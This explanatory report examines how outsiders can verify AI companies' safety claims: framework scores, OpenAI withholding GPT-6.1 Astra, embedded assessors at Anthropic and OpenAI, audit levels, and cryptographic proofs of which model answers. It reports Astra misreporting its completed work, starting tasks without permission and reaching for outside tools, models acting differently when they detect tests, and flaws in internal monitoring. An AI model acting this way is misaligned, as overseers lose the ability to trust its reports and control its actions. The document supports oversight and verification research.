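| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them. Seven companies scored zero for internal audit. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and often left it unclear who would make the final decision. The scores are low partly because the companies were compared with aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their rules. But the companies could have scored three times the median by adopting measures their competitors already used.

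The scores measure what companies write, and Stelling and colleagues list as a limitation that documented commitments may not reflect practice. They also assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company that does careful work but writes little about it will score badly, and the score cannot distinguish it from a company that does nothing. Researchers who scored companies on the 2023 White House commitments faced the same difficulty. Some of the lowest marks were for protecting models from theft, which companies have good reasons to publish little about.

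Specific promises score higher than vague ones, but they are also easier to break. The dispute over OpenAI's table was possible because the table named a safeguard. A company that says only that it "may consider" safeguards breaks no promise by leaving them out. A score also applies to only one version of a policy, and Anthropic replaced its policy about two months after the study gave it the highest score.

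A framework also cannot show whether the people meant to apply it are still there, since its text would be the same either way. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### Holding back a finished model

Withholding an unsafe model can be better evidence that a company cares about safety than a written promise to do so, because it means giving up revenue, which a company that did not care about safety would be less willing to do. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October.

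The strength of such evidence depends on how differently careful and careless companies would behave. Let a be the probability that a careful company would shelve the model, and b the probability that a careless one would. An observer should then revise the odds that the company is careful as follows:

new odds = old odds × a/b.

In an invented example, an observer initially thinks a company is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful company would have a 60 per cent chance of shelving the model, and a careless one 20 per cent. If the company shelves the model, the chance that it is careful rises to 75 per cent. But if a careless company would also have commercial reasons to shelve the model, its chance of doing so might be 45 per cent. The chance that the company is careful would then rise only to about 57 per cent.

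OpenAI had some reason to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which wrote better than its predecessors and handled long tasks with less help, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026). But in tests it misreported what it had and had not done more often than the previous version did. It also started tasks without permission and tried to use outside tools when doing so could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

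These safety problems are also product defects. Customers do not want an assistant that lies about its work, so even a careless company might have held the model back. OpenAI also gave up little by holding it back, because it planned to use the model's base for further training and for new models in the same series. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. The announcement came a day before OpenAI's developer conference and the White House meeting on AI, when a reputation for caution was especially useful.

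The decision is therefore modest evidence that OpenAI can refuse to release a finished model, and weaker evidence that the framework binds the company. Jain referred to a bar, but outsiders have no test results to compare with it. OpenAI may have been applying the framework, which lists following instructions among the reasons to trust a powerful model, or it may equally have made an ordinary decision about quality.

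Outsiders can confirm that GPT-6.1 Astra is not on sale, but they have only OpenAI's account of the reason, the test results and the revenue it gave up. They also cannot see whether employees use the model. Jain said OpenAI wanted its development to be safe inside the company too, but had "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users, which suggests that the bar for internal use is lower.

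Pauses in training are even harder to confirm, because the public doesn't lose access to a product. OpenAI's pause in August was its first over safety, according to Fortune (2026). The company said that its new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing it needs, which would be a substantial and continuing cost. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cited a pause in training and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra as examples of how the company paces its work. Anthropic has said that it delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, and that it made this decision independently of any safety incident.

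A real pause in training should slow a company's progress. OpenAI has published figures for how well successive models predict text, which might reveal a slowdown, but they come from its own internal code, and InfoCom reports that third parties cannot verify them. When Ukraine removed warheads from its missiles in the 1990s, the White House could cite the number already removed. Checking a pause in training would instead require the company's computing records, which an outside assessor could see only by working inside the company.

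## Outside assessors inside AI companies

In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that outsiders would work inside their companies and examine unpublished records. An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a company with access to its internal systems, documents or staff. An assessor could find out whether a pause in training happened, or how employees use a model that the public never sees. But the company would have to show the assessor the right records and allow their contents to be published.

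### Testing, reviewing and checking compliance

Outsiders can test a model directly. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release, according to its *Updates*. Such tests give evidence about what a model can do, but little about how the company behaves.

Outsiders can also review a company's risk report, in which the company argues that the danger from its models is low. For a pilot review in 2025, Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. A reviewer can find serious faults without running any model. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought gave little evidence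 about overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

Neither job establishes whether a company followed its own safety framework. The company might skip a test the framework required and still publish an accurate report about a harmless model. In a compliance review, an independent party would compare the company's conduct with its framework.

A compliance review could have settled much of the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project had to argue from the wording of a table, but a reviewer with internal records could have counted the employees who used the model and checked which safeguards were running. Drafts from 2025 might have shown what OpenAI meant by the table. The two sides might still have disagreed about how best to read it, but they would have had the same facts.

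The value of a compliance review depends on who does it, what they see, when they see it and what they publish. In a minimal version, a firm might spend time once a year reading documents the company selected, then announce only that the review took place. An annual review could find a breach 11 months after the deployment decision. In a thorough version, a team would interview staff, read raw records before each major release and publish a finding on every commitment. An accounting firm knows how to trace records, but it might not notice that a test left out basic techniques, as some of Anthropic's tests did in 2024.

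Companies have reasons to be wary of outside reviewers, since each one could leak a secret or have a password stolen, and reviews take up staff time. An unfavourable finding would also damage the company's reputation, although a review that could never do so would be of little use. Another problem is that compliance reviews favour vague frameworks, which are harder to break.

### How much an auditor takes on trust

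*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Level 1 represents the best of current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for all AI within about a year of the state of the art. Level 2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader review of risks across the company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

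At levels 3 and 4, auditors make still fewer assumptions. At level 4, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues think neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

The evidence could include a model's internal workings, its training process, records of the company's computing allocation and decisions, and staff interviews. How much of this an auditor sees depends on the audit's scope and level. If a company claims to have paused training, an auditor who relies on the company might read its account of the pause and question the managers responsible. An auditor with computing records could check whether the machines had stopped training. But to rule out deception, the auditor would also have to know that the records covered every machine, which is the completeness problem again.

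Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Because a company can change a model or its safeguards within days, they also want each audit finding to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. Similarly, an inspector can rely on an earlier count only until the seal is broken.

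The many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which now assess OpenAI, so some of the people calling for more auditing stand to get the work. That is a reason to check the proposal carefully, but the levels are useful because an auditor who has to state one also has to disclose how much of the company's account nobody checked.

### What government testing can settle

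Governments have also tested models. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. Britain's AI Safety Institute had already tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and shared the results with the US institute.

Testing can settle that a model is able to do something. If government testers get it to carry out a cyberattack, the company cannot plausibly claim that it lacks the ability. A clean result is weaker evidence. Suppose a model does nothing harmful in n independent attempts. At 95 per cent confidence, the highest rate of harm consistent with that result is

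1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

After 300 attempts without a harmful answer, the true rate of harmful answers could still be about 1 per cent, or 10,000 per million similar requests. That estimate assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Research by Apollo and OpenAI found that models may behave differently when they detect a test, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

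A test before release also comes too late for risks inside the company. METR argued in 2025 that such tests are not an adequate way to manage risk, because models can be dangerous before public deployment. The models that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were still in testing at OpenAI. Testing a model also doesn't show government testers how executives weighed the results. The 2024 agreements gave the American institute access to models but left the deployment decision with the companies.

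### Terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that this access excluded customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

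Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions before a report is published, but only within narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

METR was the only assessor with these terms, which belong to the highest of three tiers. Assessors in the middle tier get less access but have similar publication rights. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, was in the lowest tier and was reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said that after the review it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish.

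The need for approval weakens even the reviews that Anthropic allows. For example, if a company commissions ten reviews, six of them favourable, and blocks three of the four unfavourable ones, the public sees only seven. The favourable share rises from 60 to 86 per cent, even though every published review is honest.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, planned to place six people at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the four claims Apollo will assess: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

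METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is those researchers.

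The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI, which are the most detailed of the four.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Material on agreed claims, models and periods |
| Staff interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
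| Choice of questions | METR's own assessments of risks, incidents and practices | Four agreed claims |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute in public | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions |
| Publication | No veto by Anthropic | Two reports, with limits on what staff have said |

OpenAI agreed not to withhold or redact something merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and list questions it could not assess.

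The limits on publishing what staff say are stricter. Apollo can publish information from a conversation with an employee only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI provides an attestation, a signed statement that the fact is true. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. Apollo could look for a gap in the logs, but if the logs were outside the agreed period, it would need OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and how the refusal limited its conclusions, but not that the monitor had been off.

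### Altman's pledge

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said the November terms were much narrower. Only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and none could read Slack, the messaging system OpenAI's staff use.

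She also objected to the list of approved employees. If someone who is not on Apollo's list approaches its team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx said that interviewed employees point out what outsiders have missed. An employee who knows about a skipped test may well keep quiet if the company will hear about the conversation first. In Nepal, by contrast, UN teams interviewed the registered fighters in confidence.

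OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. They can also ask OpenAI for statements about things they have learned informally.

This is a reasonable defence of a pilot, but it does not show that OpenAI met Altman's pledge. An ordinary employee does not need permission to ask a colleague what went wrong. Mowshowitz also concludes that the terms fall short, although he praises the choice of assessors and welcomes the work. OpenAI had linked the programme to the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz thinks the programme may well satisfy the Accord, but he fears that OpenAI is retreating from Altman's stronger pledge. A second phase with private interviews would be good evidence that OpenAI is not retreating.

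The best argument for tight restrictions is security. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believed they had not reached any sensitive information. A company could reasonably conclude that assessors should use company laptops and keep files on company premises. Security is a weaker reason for the company to learn in advance which employees want to talk to assessors, particularly as Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR.

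METR had proposed its own terms on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. It asked developers to allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. Apollo's agreement largely meets the request for openness about limits, but it does not guarantee private interviews with anyone who wants to speak.

### What METR found at Anthropic

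METR had already begun another investigation at Anthropic, separate from the embedded arrangement. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a small team studied whether AI was speeding up the company's research. If it was, dangerous abilities could appear with less warning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the results.

Anthropic gave METR figures on training, computing power, staffing and the performance of unreleased models, as well as staff surveys and forecasts for future models. METR also interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many tests. METR found that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

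Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true speedup were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Lorica reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how they analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when they included models from other companies. It is therefore more certain that improvement sped up than by how much.

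According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, including recent unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. He thinks someone who looked only at public models could still have argued that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. Staff impressions were a much less reliable measure. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average. If that were true of all their work, a mere doubling in the pace of progress would be surprising.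 The employees may have overestimated the benefit, or AI may have sped up tasks that were not holding up the research.

METR also found no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It was cautious about this conclusion because it had revised its understanding of several possible bottlenecks more than once as it received more detailed information. A team with less time or access might have settled on one of the earlier conclusions.

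### A conclusion without most of its evidence

METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative for these conclusions". METR had the right to disclose the extent of the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on redacted material. It included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

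The redacted evidence often had several plausible interpretations, and METR's staff disagreed about some of it. Readers cannot weigh those interpretations themselves, and METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal for questions this important.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what drove the acceleration would expose commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is a good one, because helping other developers go faster could increase the risk that METR was studying. But both reasons apply to the same facts, so outsiders cannot tell how much Anthropic removed for safety and how much to protect its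 business. A second assessor with the same access could check METR's reasoning without publishing the secrets.

Other assessments have needed less secrecy. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR, no redacted information was important to the report's conclusions except where noted. The subject probably made this easier, since a company can often discuss how its agents misbehave without explaining how it trains them.

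Readers are worse off when an assessor cannot disclose that redactions exist. In a pilot review at OpenAI in July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, found flaws in the company's internal monitoring and did not verify the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. METR and Redwood had no right to disclose such removals independently, so readers could not have known whether anything had been removed. The two nonprofits said they expected more openness in future.

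Even a heavily redacted review can expose a misleading public statement. In its public August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that exceeding two overall seemed "plausible". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public sentence may have been accurate, but it left out how close the estimate was to two.

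In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. After reading the acceleration assessment and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further. She thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

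This comes close to a compliance review but does not establish a breach, because crossing a threshold breaks a promise only if the company then fails to do what its framework requires. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood relative to its policy.

### Who pays and who chooses

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to METR's *Featured Research*. An AI company therefore cannot punish it by cancelling a fee. In the six months to August 2026, METR raised commitments of around $71 million. But companies supply the access and free use of their models that METR needs for its work. An assessor that publishes a harsh report might not be invited back, even if nobody threatens this.

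METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflicts it cannot remove. Anthropic requires assessors to be independent of the company, for example by holding no shares and receiving no funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. These rules deal with direct payment, but Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their assessors, which experts regard as a threat to independence, according to NDTV. The witnesses to the IRA's disarmament faced a similar objection, because nobody could take part without the IRA's consent.

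Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which is some evidence of independence. But its work is mostly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work. The work may well make training safer without giving the public much independent evidence.

The teams are also small. METR has six people with employee-like access at Anthropic, and Apollo planned for six at OpenAI. Six people cannot read everything in a large company, so they depend on employees to tell them where to look, which makes the rules on interviews especially important. METR works at both companies, so it can compare their practices, but a mistake in its methods could affect its findings about both.

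Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and standard contracts to stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Such a body could protect an honest assessor from losing work after a harsh report, but only if companies had to hire accredited assessors.

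### No power to stop a deployment

According to UA.News, Anthropic compared its arrangement with banking supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The access is similar, but bank inspectors work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its conduct, whereas METR can publish a report. None of the assessors at Anthropic or OpenAI can stop a model from being deployed.

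In the deterrence inequality, embedded assessors raise p, the chance of obtaining evidence that others will believe, but they have little control over q, the chance that punishment follows. Customers, directors or governments could act on a damning report, but each would have to decide to, perhaps without seeing the evidence redacted from it. Brundage and colleagues propose sending full reports to company boards and, in some cases, to regulators, which would at least give the evidence to people who can overrule the executives.

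If private assessors had a veto, a company that chose its assessors would have a much stronger reason to choose lenient ones. A few people at a donor-funded nonprofit would also be making decisions with very large consequences, and nobody would be obliged to hear an appeal. It would be more natural for a government regulator to hold the veto, provided it had access as good as METR's.

Without such a power, an assessor's findings can influence a deployment decision only if they arrive before it. METR published its view of Anthropic's 15 July models on 5 November, 16 weeks later. By then Anthropic had finished training two newer models, and its employees did not need METR's agreement to use them.

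## Proving that the model in use is the model that was tested

An assessor's report describes the model the assessor tested. Customers who read it months later cannot tell whether the same model is answering them. The company may have retrained it, changed its instructions or switched off a filter without changing the name customers see.

GPT-4 is an early example of a model that changed between outside testing and release. Before releasing it in March 2023, OpenAI gave earlier versions to the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. The testers could not retrain the model for particular tasks, and they never had the released version, which could handle longer inputs and was better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report, which METR quotes, that these improvements were relevant to some of the weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions.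 METR later wrote that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4. Outsiders knew that the tested and released versions differed only because OpenAI told them.

A model's behaviour can also change by accident. In August 2025, a faulty update to the software that runs Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 made some of its answers worse for 56.5 hours, according to Willison (2025). Anthropic says it does not change a released model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its answers, without giving the model a new version number. If so, the weights stayed the same throughout, and checking them would not have detected the fault.

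### Comparing answers from outside

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed a check that needs no help from the company. An auditor sends the same prompts many times to a service and to a reference copy of the model, because models choose partly at random among possible answers. If the service runs the same model, its answers should resemble the reference answers as closely as each set resembles itself. Let M(P, P) be the average number of positions at which two reference answers agree, M(Q, Q) the same for two answers from the service, and M(P, Q) the average for one of each. The distance between the two is

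D = M(P, P) + M(Q, Q) − 2M(P, Q).

Suppose the reference copy answers a question "yes" 80 per cent of the time and "no" otherwise, while the service answers "yes" 60 per cent of the time. Two answers from the reference copy agree 68 per cent of the time, two from the service agree 52 per cent of the time, and one from each agree 56 per cent of the time, so D is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08. If the models were identical, D would be zero apart from sampling noise, so the auditor flags a service when D is larger than noise would explain.

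With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected altered models in a median of 77.4 per cent of trials, at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The alterations included compressing the weights and watermarking the answers. The test was much less likely to detect an alteration when the only change was rounding the weights from 32 bits to 16.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies, all offering Meta's Llama models, and flagged 11 as differing from the versions Meta released. They would have expected to flag fewer than one by chance. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Only two of the companies had disclosed changes that could affect the answers. Liang, a co-author, declared that he co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies. All of its services passed.

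The method works well for Llama because Meta publishes the weights, so anyone can run a reference copy. For a closed model, an auditor would need answers that an assessor had collected during the original tests. A pass is also weak evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. The test flagged what one of them sold as GPT-5, but the paper warns that a pass does not guarantee that a service is running the model it advertises, because the test covers only the sampled answers. This limit matters for safety because a company that removed a safeguard against bomb-making might change the answers to very few requests, and prompts taken from Wikipedia would not include those requests.

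### A fingerprint of the weights

A company that cooperates can offer much more, starting with a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing a single weight produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. The company computes the hash when the assessors test the model and publishes it with the date. Rivals cannot work out the weights from the hash.

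A published hash identifies the file the assessors tested, but not the file on the company's servers today. To check the current file, someone has to recompute the hash on the machine that serves customers. The company controls that machine and could program it to display the old hash while running a new model.

### Running the test in sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer that encrypts its memory and is designed to keep out even the machine's owner. The chip holds a secret key that, in principle, nobody can extract. It uses this key to sign a hash of the software it has loaded, and the signed statement is called an attestation.

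*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses an enclave to link a test result to a model. The auditor sends in the test code and questions, and the company sends in the weights, both encrypted, so the company cannot train the model on the questions and the auditor cannot leak the weights. The enclave hashes these inputs, runs the test and produces one overall result. It then signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes, and the statement goes into a public log. When customers later use the model through an enclave, each answer comes with an attestation that ties the prompt and the answer to the logged result.

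The prototype ran the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on Amazon's enclaves, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. These enclaves had no graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that normally run AI models, and produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. In the paper's price table, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the GPU with an ordinary processor outside an enclave. At the prototype's speed, a million-token test would take more than six days. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves with GPUs to reduce the extra cost to as little as five times.

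They also had to compress the weights to fit them into the enclave. The compressed model scored 51.4 per cent on a general knowledge test, while the full model scored 58.9 per cent on the GPU, although other settings differed too. An enclave can attest that the compressed model was made from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. A company that tested the compressed model and served the full one would recreate a milder form of the GPT-4 problem.

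All of this depends on the chip and its maker, which in the prototype was Amazon. The auditor could repeat the test on several makers' hardware so that sceptics could choose which attestation to trust, but then a flaw in any one maker's hardware could leak the weights or the questions. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what its confidential-computing GPUs protect against. That exclusion may be acceptable to a business renting a server, but it is more worrying when the party under inspection owns the building and has years to tamper with the machines.

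### Tying each answer to the tested weights

A cryptographic proof can link an answer to the weights without relying on a chip maker. Checking the proof can also be much quicker than repeating the calculation. Most of a language model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a company claims that C is the product of tables A and B, each with n rows and n columns. A checker can draw a random column of numbers, r, and compare A(Br) with Cr. This takes about 3n² multiplications, while calculating C directly takes n³. For n = 4,096, the check needs about 1,400 times fewer multiplications, and a wrong C will almost certainly fail it. Proof systems for AI apply more elaborate checks to the whole calculation, some without revealing the weights.

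Anthropic published one such system, FlashProve, on 2 November 2026. Anthropic built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The company serving a model first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which takes about 39 minutes to prepare and covers roughly 16 million requests. It can then attach a proof to each answer. In tests on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, one GPU handled about 110 tokens per second. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens was about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checked it in 17 to 21 seconds. Proving used about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load.

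At FlashProve's rate, proving 1,000 tokens would take about nine seconds. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to do this for the same model, according to Anthropic's account in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Another developer, Attestable, reports 53 to 77 tokens per second on a different model but has not published its code.

Proving every answer would still take a great deal of computation, but an outside inspector may need only a sample. Suppose the company must keep every request and answer, and the inspector later chooses some at random for proof. If the company used another model for 1 per cent of its answers, and each proof reliably exposed a swap, checking 300 answers would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. At the reported speed, 300 requests of 1,024 tokens would occupy one GPU for about 47 minutes.

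This estimate is too generous because, as Solberg (2026) explains in *Sable*, a standard FlashProve proof covers only one token of the answer. Another model would often have chosen the same token. If it did so nine times out of ten, the outsider would need about 3,000 proofs, which would take about eight hours on one GPU. A large company could still afford that.

False alarms are a bigger obstacle. AI companies normally run their models with floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding can vary with how the machine groups requests. FlashProve's proofs cover a version of the model that uses whole numbers. Solberg reports that the two versions' top-ranked tokens differed at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 per cent in another. An honest company that served the ordinary version would therefore fail about 20 to 28 of 300 one-token proofs, while the outsider would be looking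 for about three swapped answers among them. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 replies from the ordinary version matched the whole-number version's top-ranked token at every position.

A company can avoid these false alarms by serving the whole-number version to customers. Solberg's own system, Sable, works this way and proves the entire reply, including any random choices. It proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds, and proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the same tokens. Solberg gives an error bound of 2⁻¹⁰³, so a false proof has practically no chance of passing. But the whole-number model predicts text somewhat less well than the original. The proofs also leak information, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

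The alternative is to tolerate small differences. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, a preprint by an independent researcher, leaves the company's normal software running and checks random pieces of the calculation afterwards. If a fraction σ of the work is wrong, k random checks will find an error with probability

1 − (1 − σ)^k.

By default, Song sets σ at one half and makes 105 checks in each of three groups. A cheater who skipped half the work would pass all the checks in one group with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. The probability has to be this low because the cheater could keep generating new proofs in private until one passed. But a company that altered just under half of the computation, or replaced just under half of the tokens, would be within the rules on every answer. Lowering σ to 10 per cent would require 2,073 checks in total instead of 315, and about 6.6 times the proving work.

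Song defends the default by pointing out that the usual frauds save money, and that switching to a cheaper model changes almost all the computation. This is a good argument for a customer who fears being overcharged, but it is much weaker for safety, because a company could make a model more dangerous while changing very little of its computation.

People who can see the weights can use spot checks that take less computation. With *TOPLOC*, the company stores compact fingerprints of the model's intermediate values, and a checker running the same model compares them with its own. In its developers' tests, the method produced no false positives or false negatives. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, record the calculation and check only randomly chosen paths through it. They report that this cut proving times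 from minutes to milliseconds on small models. An embedded assessor could use something like TOPLOC without an elaborate proof, but would need to see customers' requests, which METR's access at Anthropic excludes.

### One weight and one instruction

The final part of the chain is a record of the safeguards around the model. In an invented example, a company logs the hash 7c1e for the model's weights and b904 for its configuration, both shortened here to four characters. The configuration includes a filter's settings and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation). An attested test finds that this combination refuses 98 per cent of dangerous requests.

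The company then changes one weight from 0.41 to 0.42. The hash that the server attests changes to, say, 2ad8, and any customer whose software checks it would know immediately. If the company had only published a hash, without attestation or proofs, nobody outside would notice. Comparing the two models' answers would hardly help, because changing one weight among billions rarely changes an answer.

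Next, the company restores the weight but deletes the instruction "Do not help anyone make explosives". The weights hash to 7c1e again, so customers who check only the weights see a match even though the product is less safe. If the attestation also covers the configuration, the hash is no longer b904 and the customers' software raises an alarm. Correcting a spelling mistake would raise the same alarm, so an assessor who can read both versions has to decide whether the old test result still applies.

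Such alarms could be frequent. Anthropic says that it periodically updates the system prompt for its own apps and that the prompt includes the current date, so a hash of the full text would change every day. The company could instead hash a template with a blank for the date, but an assessor would have to check that only a date could fill the blank. Retraining also changes the hash of the weights, even if it makes the model safer. An enclave can rerun an automated test after each change, but a human review, such as METR's review of Anthropic's July models, can take months. A company should not have to wait that long to fix a security flaw, so assessors would have to agree in advance which changes can go ahead before a new test.

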